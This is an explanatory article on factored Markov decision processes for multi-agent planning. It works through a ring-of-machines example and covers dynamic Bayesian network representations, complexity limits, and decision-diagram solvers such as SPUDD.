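# Factored Markov decision processes for large multi-agent systems with sparse neighbour interactions

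## Why does planning for many agents blow up?

A factored Markov decision process is a mathematical model for planning under uncertainty in systems with many parts. It builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), which models step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers introduced MDPs in the 1950s. According to Boutilier (2000), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, artificial intelligence researchers adopted them in the 1990s as their standard model for planning when actions have uncertain effects.

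A factored Markov decision process describes the state of a system as a list of variables and gives each variable its own small table of transition probabilities. It suits systems of many agents in which each agent directly affects only a few others, such as computers in a network or production cells that pass parts along a factory line. Ordinary planning methods treat such a system as a single whole, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of agents.

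### Markov decision processes

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. A state describes the system at one moment. At every step the decision maker picks an action $a$ in the current state $s$ and receives the reward $R(s,a)$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This assumption is fairly mild because a modeller can include whatever part of the past matters in the state, although doing so makes the set of states larger.

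*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. If the model tracks only the robot's location (five places) and whether mail is waiting, there are ten states. Adding the laboratory's tidiness on a five-point scale and three more yes-or-no facts raises the number to 400. Each new feature multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take.

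A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare policies, one needs a single score for an endless stream of rewards, and the usual choice is a discounted sum: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value function of a policy gives, for every state, the discounted total that the policy earns on average from there on. The optimal value function $V^*$ gives the highest total that any policy can reach from each state. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957:

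$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The bracket adds the immediate reward to the expected discounted value of the next state. Once $V^*$ is known, choosing the action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy.

A single computer is enough to try this out. Suppose that a working machine earns 1 per step and still works at the next step with probability 0.95, while a failed machine earns nothing and recovers by itself with probability 0.0475. Rebooting forfeits the step's earnings and guarantees a working machine at the next step. The probabilities come from a network-administration problem called SysAdmin, which Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, use as their test case. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the best policy reboots only after a failure, and the Bellman equation becomes two lines:

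$$V(\text{working}) = 1 + 0.95\,[\,0.95\,V(\text{working}) + 0.05\,V(\text{failed})\,]$$
$$V(\text{failed}) = 0.95\,V(\text{working})$$

The optimal value is 19.09 for a working machine and 18.14 for a failed one. Leaving a failed machine alone for one step and acting optimally afterwards is worth only 17.27.

### Three ways to solve an MDP exactly

Exact planning mostly relies on three methods. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) analyses how much computation each one needs for $N$ states and $M$ actions.

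Value iteration starts from a guess for the value of every state and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to all states in repeated sweeps. If every guess is zero, the values after $k$ sweeps are the best totals for a problem that lasts $k$ steps. For the single machine, the first sweep gives 1 (working) and 0 (failed), the second 1.90 and 0.95, and the third 2.76 and 1.81. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to 19.09 and 18.14. A sweep takes on the order of $MN^2$ arithmetic steps, because every state and action needs a sum over all next states. The method needs more sweeps as $\gamma$ gets closer to 1.

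Policy iteration improves a whole policy in rounds. Each round computes the current policy's value function by solving $N$ linear equations in $N$ unknowns, which takes about $N^3$ steps, and then uses those values to switch to better actions where they exist. For example, a policy that never reboots the single machine has a value of 13.34 when the machine is working and 6.33 when it has failed. Rebooting a failed machine would be worth $0.95 \times 13.34 = 12.67$, which is more than 6.33, so the method switches that action. The next evaluation gives 19.09 and 18.14, no further switch helps, and the method stops. For a fixed discount factor, Littman and colleagues show that the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the problem.

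The exact linear program turns the Bellman equation into an optimisation problem with linear constraints. It has one unknown $V(s)$ per state, and for every state and action it requires that $V(s) \ge R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. These constraints keep every $V(s)$ at or above its optimal value, and minimising the sum of the unknowns makes each one equal to that value. There are $N$ unknowns and $NM$ constraints, so the single machine has two unknowns and four constraints.

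The first proof that MDPs can be solved in polynomial time used the linear program. The older algorithms behind that proof take a number of steps that also depends on how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Littman and colleagues pointed out that a linear-programming algorithm without this dependence would yield one for MDPs. Even such an algorithm would help little with large systems of agents, because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of listed states and actions, and those lists grow exponentially with the number of agents.

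All three methods store one value per state. Value iteration updates these values, policy iteration solves for them, and the linear program uses them as its unknowns.

### A ring of machines

In the multi-agent case, several agents act at once and share one reward. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, describes this setting as a cooperative game in which all players have the same utility function. Formally, it is still a single MDP. Its state is the joint state (the states of all agents), its action is the joint action (one choice per agent), and its reward is the total over all agents. If every agent can see the joint state, an optimal policy for this MDP is the best the team can do.

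Take $n$ machines in a ring. Each machine is either working or failed, and each has an agent that may reboot it. A machine's next state depends on its own state, on the state of its predecessor in the ring, and on whether its agent reboots it:

| Machine now | Predecessor now | Chance of working next, no reboot | Chance of working next, after reboot |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 | 1 |
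| working | failed | 0.475 | 1 |
| failed | working | 0.0475 | 1 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 | 1 |

A machine earns 1 in every step in which it works and its agent leaves it running. A reboot costs that step's earnings.

This ring combines and simplifies two published versions. The probabilities come from a version in which a single administrator looks after the whole network and can reboot at most one machine per step. In the other, from *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* by Guestrin, Koller and Parr, each machine has its own agent and a richer state, consisting of a status (good, faulty or dead) and a load (idle, loaded or process successful). Rebooting a machine in that version destroys its running process, which the simplified ring represents as lost earnings. Each machine has nine possible states, so $n$ machines have $9^n$ joint states, which is more than $10^{28}$ for 30 agents.

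The agents cannot plan separately, because a failed machine halves its successor's chance of staying up, from 0.95 to 0.475, and an agent that considered only its own earnings would ignore that damage. The direct approach is therefore to plan for the ring as a whole. The table below shows the size of that problem, with the last column assuming eight bytes per stored number.

| Machines | Joint states (and as many joint actions) | Entries in the full transition table | Memory for one value function |
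|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 8 kilobytes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 8 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{90}$ | $10^{31}$ bytes |

With 30 machines there are $2^{30}$ joint states, $2^{30}$ joint actions and $2^{30}$ possible next states, so the transition table has $2^{90}$ entries. The value function takes only 8.6 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop. Guestrin and colleagues called an explicit value function infeasible beyond about ten machines, but that limit is too strict for storage today. The real obstacle is computation, since one sweep of value iteration over the full table would take 39 years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

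A rebooted machine has only one possible next state, so many entries are zero. Skipping them leaves $6^{30}$ entries, and a sweep takes about two and a half days. Value iteration from zero needs about 125 sweeps to guarantee values within 1 of the true ones, so the whole computation takes most of a year. Adding ten machines would multiply the time per sweep by sixty million.

Better solvers for general MDPs move this boundary only slightly. *madupite* (2025) presents software that spreads the work over a computing cluster and is designed for MDPs with more than a million states, and *Inside madupite* (2025) demonstrates exact solutions for problems too large for a laptop's memory. A ring of 20 machines has about a million joint states and a million joint actions. Doubling the computing hardware is not enough to add even one machine, because each added machine doubles the number of states,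 actions and next states.

### States, actions and next states

These three sources of growth are worth separating because different methods remove different ones. Each appears in the Bellman equation, which holds for every joint state and contains a maximum over all joint actions and a sum over all possible next states. Powell's *Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2009) makes nearly the same division in its "three curses of dimensionality": state variables with many components, random outcomes whose expectation is hard to compute, and decisions with many components.

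The best-known cause is the growth in the number of states. *Backward Approximate Dynamic Programming* puts the practical limit for listing states at three or four dimensions. The limit depends on how many values each dimension has, and for two-valued machines it rises to a few dozen. The common remedy is to replace the table with a formula that approximates the value function using few adjustable numbers. This reduces the number of values to store but does not by itself make the maximum or the sum easier to compute.

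The number of next states matters because the planner has to compute an expectation over them. It can avoid this sum by simulation, drawing one possible next state at random, updating its estimate, and letting the errors average out over many draws. Powell describes a family of such methods, including Q-learning, which estimates the value of each state-action pair from observed transitions and doesn't need the transition probabilities. In a ring of 30 machines, however, a table of these pairs would have $2^{60}$ entries.

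Planning for many agents is harder than planning for one because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the original SysAdmin problem, a single administrator of a 30-machine network can reboot one machine or do nothing, which gives 31 choices. If 30 agents each decide whether to reboot their own machine, they have 1.07 billion joint choices. Guestrin and colleagues note in their multi-agent work that their earlier algorithms avoided the blow-up in states but still listed every action, and so were of no use for teams. Even after planning, a team that knew the exact value function would have to compare over a billion joint actions at every step.

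With 30 machines, a method that removed two of the three blow-ups would leave about a billion items, which a computer can routinely go through. With 100 machines, even one remaining blow-up would leave too many items for any computer to go through.

The ring's structure suggests that all three might be avoidable. However long the ring is, each machine's next state depends directly only on its current state, its agent's choice and the state of one predecessor, so thirty tables of eight numbers describe all $2^{90}$ transitions. An agent and the agents that directly affect it form a neighbourhood, and here every neighbourhood has two members. Researchers in factored planning hope that the computation needed to find a good policy can scale with the size of the neighbourhoods, so that a ring of 100 machines would take perhaps three or four times as much computation as a ring of 30.

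Boutilier suggested in his 2000 survey that if transition probabilities and rewards are regular, value functions and policies may be regular too, and may therefore have compact descriptions. He cited methods that exploit this regularity to solve problems with up to one billion states exactly. That is about as many joint states as 30 two-state machines have, but the figure covers only states, so it is unclear how the methods would cope with a billion actions.

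Over time, however, influence in the ring spreads beyond the neighbourhood. A failure at machine 1 makes a failure at machine 2 more likely one step later and at machine 3 a step after that, and within 29 steps it can affect machine 30. The exact value of a joint state may therefore depend on every machine at once, even though each machine responds directly to at most one other.

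## How does a factored model describe a huge system in little space?

A ring of 30 machines has $2^{90}$ transition probabilities, all of which are products of a few distinct numbers. A factored MDP stores only those numbers and a rule for multiplying them. The state variable $X_i$ records whether machine $i$ works, and $X_1,\dots,X_n$ together make up the joint state.

### The network and the product formula

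A Bayesian network is a directed graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows mark direct dependence. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Dean and Kanazawa used such a network in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (1989) to reason about causes and about how long facts stay true. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt brought this kind of model to MDPs in *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (1995), and Guestrin and colleagues credit them with the idea of a factored MDP.

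Planners mostly use the two-slice dynamic Bayesian network. One layer of nodes represents the current variables, $X_1,\dots,X_n$, a second layer represents the same variables one step later, $X_1',\dots,X_n'$, and arrows run from the first layer to the second. If there is no arrow from $X_7$ to $X_9'$, then once the parents of $X_9'$ are known, the current state of machine 7 doesn't improve a one-step prediction for machine 9.

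The network must also represent actions. For the single administrator, Guestrin and colleagues draw a separate network for each action, which makes 31 networks for thirty machines. With an agent at every machine, the same approach would take $2^{30}$ networks. *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments* (Guestrin, 2003) therefore makes each agent's action a node $A_i$, so that one network covers every joint action. In the ring, the parents of $X_i'$ are $X_i$, $X_{i-1}$ and $A_i$.

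The joint transition probability is then a product of table entries. Writing $N(i)$ for the neighbourhood of agent $i$, which in the ring consists of machines $i-1$ and $i$:

$$P(x'\mid x,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\big(x_i'\mid x_{N(i)},a_i\big)$$

Suppose machine 1 has failed, the other 29 work, and only agent 1 reboots. The probability that all thirty machines work at the next step is the product of one factor per machine. Machine 1's factor is 1, machine 2's is 0.475 because its predecessor is down, and each of the other 28 machines has a factor of 0.95. The product is $1\times 0.475\times 0.95^{28}\approx 0.113$. Without the reboot, machine 1's factor falls to 0.0475 and the product to 0.0054. The reboot does not protect machine 2 during this step, because machine 2's table depends on machine 1's state before the reboot takes effect.

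In a factored MDP, the reward is also a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables, called the function's scope. In the ring, the reward is $\sum_i R_i(x_i,a_i)$, where each $R_i$ has scope $\{X_i,A_i\}$.

### Counting the numbers

Each machine's table has eight rows and needs only one number per row, because the chance of failure is one minus that number. Thirty machines therefore need 240 transition numbers, against $2^{90}$ for the full table. The rewards add four numbers per machine. Since all the machines in this ring are alike, a single table of eight numbers would work for a ring of any length. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses identical agents in its experiments so that they can share one set of learned parameters, which carries over to graphs of other sizes.

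In general, let each of $n$ agents have $S$ local states and $M$ actions, and let its next state depend on its own action and on the states of the $k$ agents in its neighbourhood. The model then needs

$$n\,S^{k}\,M\,(S-1)$$

numbers. The count grows linearly with the number of agents and exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. Thirty two-state machines on a grid, where each has up to four neighbours besides itself, need at most 1,920 numbers. With neighbourhoods of ten the figure is 61,440. If every machine affects every other, it is 64 billion, which is still far below $2^{90}$ because the formula continues to treat the thirty next states separately.

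Splitting a single agent's state into several variables can also save space. In Guestrin's multi-agent version of SysAdmin, each machine has a status and a load, each with three possible values. The next status depends on the current status, the predecessor's status and the action, and the next load depends on the current load, the current status and the action. Each of these two tables has 18 rows with two free numbers per row, which makes 72 numbers per machine. A single nine-valued variable per machine would require 162 rows with eight free numbers each, or 1,296 numbers. Similarly, Boutilier and colleagues describe the office robot's counterclockwise movement with 66 numbers, where the full matrix over 400 states has 160,000 entries. The count rises to 118 when the robot also delivers coffee on its way, because its location and its coffee then affect each other.

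The SysAdmin probabilities vary between publications. For the four cases without a reboot, Guestrin's dissertation uses 0.9, 0.5, 0.09 and 0.05 instead of the ring's values, but the structure is the same. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) still presents the problem as a classic example of a factored MDP.

### Independence given the present

The product formula assumes that, given the current joint state and joint action, the machines' next states are independent of one another. This is weaker than assuming that the machines themselves are independent. Suppose nobody reboots any machine, and an observer knows that machines 2 and 30 work but gives machine 1 only an even chance of working. If the observer finds machine 1 working one step later, the chance that machine 2 also works at that step is 0.93. If the observer finds that machine 1 has failed, the chance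 is 0.50. The two next states are correlated because both depend on machine 1's present state, which the observer doesn't know. The correlation disappears for someone who knows that state. Guestrin notes that over many steps all the variables in such a network usually become correlated.

The assumption that the next-state variables are independent given the current state fails when one chance event changes several of them in the same step. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a robot that has a 0.3 probability of spilling its coffee when it leaves the hallway. If it loses the coffee, it also loses any mail it is carrying half of the time. The mail's next state then depends on the coffee's next state, even when the current state is fully known. The network can express this with an arrow inside the second layer, from the next coffee variable to the next mail variable. The joint probability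 is then the probability of the coffee outcome times the probability of the mail outcome given the coffee outcome.

A common shock is the large-scale version of the spilled coffee. Suppose a power cut hits the site with probability 0.01 per step and stops all thirty machines. A product model that gave each machine its own 1 percent chance of losing power would put the probability that all thirty lose it together at $10^{-60}$. To repair the model, one adds a variable $U'$ for the power supply during the step, with an arrow to every machine's next state:

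$$P(u',x'\mid x,a)=P(u')\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\big(x_i'\mid x_{N(i)},a_i,u'\big)$$

Each table doubles to 16 rows, but the model is still small, at 481 numbers. The influence of the power supply is no longer local, though, and once a planner averages over $U'$, the next states do not separate into independent factors. The other possible repair is to merge the correlated variables into one, but Boutilier (2013), in *Correlated Action Effects in Decision Theoretic Regression*, warns that this is often unnatural and can make the model much larger. Merging all thirty machines would bring back the full table.

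### What "sparse" can mean

Papers on sparse or local interaction make several different assumptions under the same name. The differences are easy to see in the ring, where they change the number of distinct probabilities per machine:

| Assumption | The machine's next state depends on | Numbers per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Transition independence | its own state and action | 4 |
| Neighbours' states matter | its own state and action, and the predecessor's state | 8 |
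| Neighbours' states and actions matter | the states and actions of both machines | 16 |
| Context-specific dependence | both states if there is no reboot, and neither after a reboot | 5 |

In the ring as defined, rebooting machine 4 affects machine 5 only through machine 4's state one step later. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) defines a factored MDP more broadly, so that an agent's next state can also depend on its neighbours' actions. This definition would suit a network in which rebooting a machine also immediately broke its successor's connections. Agents 4 and 5 would then jointly determine what happens to machine 5 in the next step, so the broader definition affects planning as well as storage.

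Transition independence goes the other way and removes every link between the agents' transitions. Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, write it as

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=P_0(s_0'\mid s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$$

where $s_0$ is the state of an environment that the agents cannot influence. Robots that move without getting in each other's way are a typical case. The paper also measures how far a system departs from this ideal. Its number $\delta$ is the largest change that the other agents can cause in the probability distribution of one agent's next state, and $\delta=0$ means transition independence. For the ring $\delta$ is 0.475, the drop in a working machine's survival chance when its predecessor has failed. The ring is sparse, but it is a long way from transition independence.

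Agents with independent transitions may still have to coordinate because they share a reward. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2015) studies contractors who each plan their own road maintenance. One contractor's work never changes the progress of another's, but simultaneous work on nearby roads causes more disruption than the separate jobs added together, and the contractors pay joint fines for it. Only certain combinations of jobs incur these fines, so once a contractor has finished every job that could clash with someone else's, its remaining plan affects only itself.

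*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) separates such cases with three graphs, which show who affects whose state, who affects whose reward, and who observes whom. Its example is a building with a temperature controller in every zone. Heat passes through shared walls, so adjacent zones are linked in the state graph. If each controller measures and maintains only its own zone's temperature, the other two graphs have no links. For the road contractors, the links are in the reward graph. The ring has links between neighbours in the state graph, none in the reward graph, and, as long as every agent sees the joint state, all possible links in the observation graph. The phrase "the interaction graph is sparse" is therefore ambiguous unless the author specifies which graph is meant.

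Context-specific dependence concerns when a neighbour matters. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define it for ordinary Bayesian networks. In simplified form, $X$ is independent of $Y$ in the context $c$ if

$$P(X\mid c,Y)=P(X\mid c)$$

for every value of $Y$ that can occur together with $c$. The context is a particular assignment of values, such as "the agent reboots", and the independence may fail under any other assignment. Their opening example has a variable with three yes-or-no parents, and its table shrinks from eight distributions to five because the other two parents are irrelevant whenever the first one is true. The ring's table shrinks in the same way: after a reboot all four rows contain a 1, which leaves five distinct numbers per machine and 150 in total. A plain table cannot use this repetition, but a decision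 tree that branches on the reboot first can.

The space saving is larger when many agents could affect a given agent but only a few do at any one time. Guestrin and colleagues describe a factory cell that anodises parts and may receive them from any other cell. When the work order is for a cylindrical part, only the cells with a lathe can affect the quality of the result. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) applies this idea to multi-agent systems by letting the set of agents that influence agent $i$ vary with that agent's state. A fixed graph is the special case in which that set never changes. For agents that move, a fixed graph would have to include an arrow from every agent that might ever come close, and the tables would be as large as if all of them were close at once.

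### Hubs and other poor fits

A hub is an agent linked to many others, and its effect on the size of the model depends on the direction of the arrows. A server that affects all thirty machines adds one parent to each machine's table, which doubles the size of each table. A monitoring station whose next state depends on all thirty machines needs a table with more than a billion rows.

A simple rule can replace some large tables. In Guestrin and colleagues' model, each failed neighbour can independently cause a working machine to fail, a pattern known as a noisy-or. If each failed neighbour halves the survival chance, as in the ring, a working machine with $m$ failed neighbours survives with probability $0.95\times0.5^m$. Even if some neighbours have more influence than others, the rule needs only one number per neighbour. The description stays small, but the machine's next state still depends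 on all its neighbours, so any planning method whose computation grows with neighbourhood size must still account for them all.

Limits on joint actions also link agents whose tables are separate. In the original SysAdmin problem, a single administrator can reboot only one machine per step, so rebooting machine 3 rules out rebooting machine 20, however far apart they are in the network. Scharpff and colleagues describe shared limited resources as a global coupling and leave open whether their method could still exploit sparse rewards under such limits.

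Guestrin cites BlocksWorld, a planning problem in which an agent arranges blocks on a table, as a poor fit for factored MDPs. Any block can end up on or under any other, so almost every variable has almost every other variable as a parent, and context-specific tables do not help. The rules are nevertheless short when stated for blocks in general. For example, a block can move if nothing is on top of it. Planning languages that use such general rules represent BlocksWorld compactly, but a factored MDP does not, because it needs a separate variable for each fact about each block.

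## When does a small model also have a small solution?

The 240 transition numbers of a 30-machine ring determine its optimal value function, but that function has a value for each of a billion joint states. It has a short description only if the values follow some pattern, such as many states sharing one value, or every value being a sum of a few terms. Sparse links between variables do not guarantee such a pattern, because effects that are local in one step spread in later steps.

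### Influence moves one machine per step

Suppose nobody reboots any machine. If all machines work now, machine 5 works at the next step with probability 0.95, whatever machine 3 is doing, because machine 5's table covers only machines 4 and 5. To look two steps ahead, one adds up the four possible states of machines 4 and 5 at the step in between:

$$0.95\cdot0.95\cdot0.95+0.95\cdot0.05\cdot0.475+0.05\cdot0.95\cdot0.0475+0.05\cdot0.05\cdot0.0238\approx0.882$$

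Now let machine 3 be down and all the others work. Machine 4's chance of surviving the first step falls to 0.475, and the same sum becomes

$$0.95\cdot0.475\cdot0.95+0.95\cdot0.525\cdot0.475+0.05\cdot0.475\cdot0.0475+0.05\cdot0.525\cdot0.0238\approx0.667$$

If only machine 2 fails, machine 5's chance of working three steps later drops from 0.803 to 0.710. The effect weakens with distance, and some approximate methods exploit this, but an exact solution must include even the weakest effects. *APRICODD* (St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier, 2000) describes how influence tends to "bleed" through the network until many variables matter for predicting value.

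The same growth appears in value iteration. If the values start at zero, the first sweep gives each joint state a value equal to the number of working machines. After the second sweep, a machine contributes 1.90 if it and its predecessor both work, 1.45 if it works but its predecessor has failed, and 0.95 if it has failed. After the third, a working machine with a working predecessor contributes 2.74 if the machine before that predecessor also works and 2.55 if that machine has failed. After $k$ sweeps, each contribution depends on $k$ machines, and after 30 it depends on the whole ring.

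In the second sweep, each agent can choose its action alone, because agent 5's choice, for example, affects only machine 5's contribution. From the third sweep on, machine 6's contribution depends on whether machine 5 works at the next step, so agent 5's choice affects both contributions. The planner then has to choose actions jointly when they affect the same contribution, and the maximum of such a sum need not be a sum of small functions.

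With the ring's particular numbers, however, the optimal policy is for each agent to reboot its machine exactly when it has failed, whatever the state of the other machines. Let $D$ be the most that the failure of one machine can reduce the optimal value. The failure loses one step's reward, the agent can then reboot without losing any more, and in the meantime the successor's chance of surviving drops by at most 0.475. Hence $D\le 1+0.95\cdot0.475\,D$, which gives $D\le1.82$. Rebooting a working machine loses a reward of 1 and raises its survival chance by at most 0.525, which is worth at most $0.95\cdot0.525\cdot1.82\approx0.91$, so it is never worthwhile. Rebooting a failed machine loses no reward, so it is always optimal.

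A one-line policy can therefore have a value function that depends on every machine. The policy is no longer simple when the agents compete for a shared resource. If an administrator can reboot only one machine per step, and machines 3 and 20 are both down, the choice depends on how delaying each reboot would affect the machines that follow it. Guestrin and colleagues note that in a ring this choice may depend on the status of every machine.

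### What complexity theory rules out

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that solving an MDP is P-complete when its states are listed explicitly. The problem is therefore among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time, and highly parallel algorithms probably cannot solve it much faster. A factored model does not list its states, so the same algorithms take time exponential in the length of its description.

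No algorithm can solve every compactly described planning problem in polynomial time. In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) considered such problems where a planner must reach a goal with at least a given probability. Deciding whether a successful plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is then intractable only if PSPACE is larger than P, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Littman also showed that the result does not depend on the notation, because several ways of writing such problems translate into one another with at most a polynomial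 increase in size.

The difficulty depends heavily on what the planner must produce. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, found that several versions of the search for small plans are complete for NP^PP. Roughly, problems in this class involve finding a short object whose quality is a hard counting problem to check. For a small plan, the probability of success is a sum over exponentially many random outcomes. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* and their earlier *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, classified problems with a fixed number of steps by type of policy and form of description. The classes range from logarithmic space, which suits parallel computers, to exponential space. *Complexity of Probabilistic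 Planning under Average Rewards* covers policies judged by long-run average reward, where a compact description again raises the difficulty from polynomial to exponential time.

These theorems leave open whether a good policy might be short even though it is hard to find. A three-colouring of a map, for example, is short and quick to check, but finding one may take very long. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proves that some factored MDPs have no short policy that is even close to good. The proof assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. It gives a family of factored MDPs such that, for any two polynomials $p$ and $q$, there are infinitely many $n$ for which no circuit of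 size $p(n)$ computes a policy that earns more than $1/q(n)$ of the optimum. Circuits can compute all the standard parametric formulas, so choosing a different formula does not avoid the result.

The proof turns an Arthur–Merlin game into an MDP. In this game, Arthur is a computer with a fair coin and limited time, and Merlin is a player with unlimited computing power who tries to convince Arthur that the answer to some yes-or-no question is yes. They exchange bits for polynomially many rounds. If the answer is yes, Merlin has a strategy that makes Arthur accept. If it is no, Arthur rejects with overwhelming probability whatever Merlin does. Complexity theorists had already proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a game.

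In the MDP, the state variables are the bits of Arthur's memory, the action is Merlin's next bit, the coin flips supply the randomness, and the only reward comes when Arthur accepts. The expected reward of the best policy equals the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly. If a small circuit computed a nearly optimal policy, one could use it to choose Merlin's bits, simulate the game many times with random coin flips, and answer yes if any run ends in acceptance. A small circuit would then solve a problem that, by assumption, no small circuit can solve.

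The construction meets nearly every condition that might seem to make factored planning easy. There are only two actions, the reward depends on a single variable, and each variable has a bounded number of parents. Arthur's memory can even be a line of cells in which each cell's next content depends only on its current content, its neighbours and the position of the read/write head. Giving each cell its own agent would not help, since only the choice of the agent at the head would matter. A model with sparse neighbour interactions on a line can therefore still have no short good policy.

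A short formula for the optimal value function cannot exist in this family either. At most one coin is flipped per step, so a planner with such a formula could compare the two actions by evaluating it a few times, which would itself be a short policy. Allender and colleagues also show, under a stronger assumption, that small circuits cannot come within an exponential factor of the optimum.

Liberatore (2004) studied the size of policies for MDPs described by circuits and independently reached similar conclusions, but without the result on approximation. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved a separation for a weaker kind of circuit, whose depth stays constant as the input grows. For a broad class of MDPs, such circuits can represent the transitions and rewards in polynomial size but need exponential size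 to represent the optimal state-action values. This result does not depend on the unproved assumption, but it covers less, because a function that is hard for constant-depth circuits may be easy for slightly deeper ones.

These are all worst-case results about families of problems. They rule out a method that works for every factored model, but not methods that work when the values happen to have a usable pattern.

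### Grouping states that share a value

The earliest exact methods for factored MDPs group states with equal values and treat each group as one state. Boutilier and colleagues introduced structured policy iteration in 1995, and *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000) developed the approach into tree-based versions of the standard planning algorithms. Decision trees hold the transition probabilities, rewards, policy and value function. Each internal node represents a variable, and its branches are that variable's values. Each leaf holds one number or action for all the states that reach it, so the algorithm does its arithmetic once per leaf.

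*SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) shows one step of the computation on a small factory example. Eight yes-or-no variables describe two parts that an agent must join and paint, giving 256 states. Six of the variables, such as whether part A is punched, determine whether the parts are ready for bolting. The reward is 10 if the parts are connected and painted, 5 if they are connected but unpainted, and 0 otherwise, so a tree with three leaves represents it. The discount factor is 0.9.

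To find the value of bolting now and collecting one more reward afterwards, the planner starts from the reward tree and reads it as a statement about the next step. The root variable is whether the parts will be connected. Bolting leaves them connected with probability 0.9 if they are already connected or are ready, and otherwise they stay apart. The planner therefore replaces the root by a tree over the current variables that separates these cases. Paint matters only where a connection is possible, and bolting does not change it, so the planner splits those branches by whether the parts are painted now. At each leaf it multiplies the expected next reward by 0.9 and adds the current reward:

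| Parts now | Value of bolting |
|---|---|
| connected, painted | $10+0.9\cdot0.9\cdot10=18.1$ |
| connected, unpainted | $5+0.9\cdot0.9\cdot5=9.05$ |
| apart but ready, painted | $0.9\cdot0.9\cdot10=8.1$ |
| apart but ready, unpainted | $0.9\cdot0.9\cdot5=4.05$ |
| apart and not ready | 0 |

The planner does five calculations for this action instead of 256. It repeats the process for every other action, overlays the resulting trees, and keeps the largest value in each region. This completes one sweep of value iteration, and the next starts from the new tree. A variable enters the tree only if it affects the value in some context.

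A tree wastes space when different conditions lead to the same outcome. "Ready" covers several combinations of the six facts, and the tree must repeat the branch for paint under each of them. An algebraic decision diagram avoids this by merging identical subtrees into one. It also requires the variables to appear in the same order along every path, which gives each function exactly one reduced diagram for that order. For the success of bolting, a full table has 128 entries, a tree has 11 internal nodes and 12 leaves, and the diagram has 7 internal nodes and 2 leaves. Because the order is fixed, some functions have a diagram exponentially larger than a well-chosen tree.

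SPUDD runs value iteration on such diagrams. Hoey and colleagues tested it on larger versions of the factory problem and compared the size of the final value function with the trees that structured policy iteration produced:

| Problem | States in SPUDD's version | Internal nodes in the diagram | Leaves in the diagram | Internal nodes in the tree | SPUDD's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factory | 131,072 | 828 | 147 | 6,721 | 78 seconds |
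| factory0 | 524,288 | 1,137 | 147 | 15,794 | 111 seconds |
| factory1 | 2.1 million | 2,169 | 178 | 31,676 | 279 seconds |
| factory3 | 33.6 million | 4,711 | 208 | 138,056 | 1 hour |
| factory4 | 268 million | 7,431 | 238 | too large to run | 4 hours |

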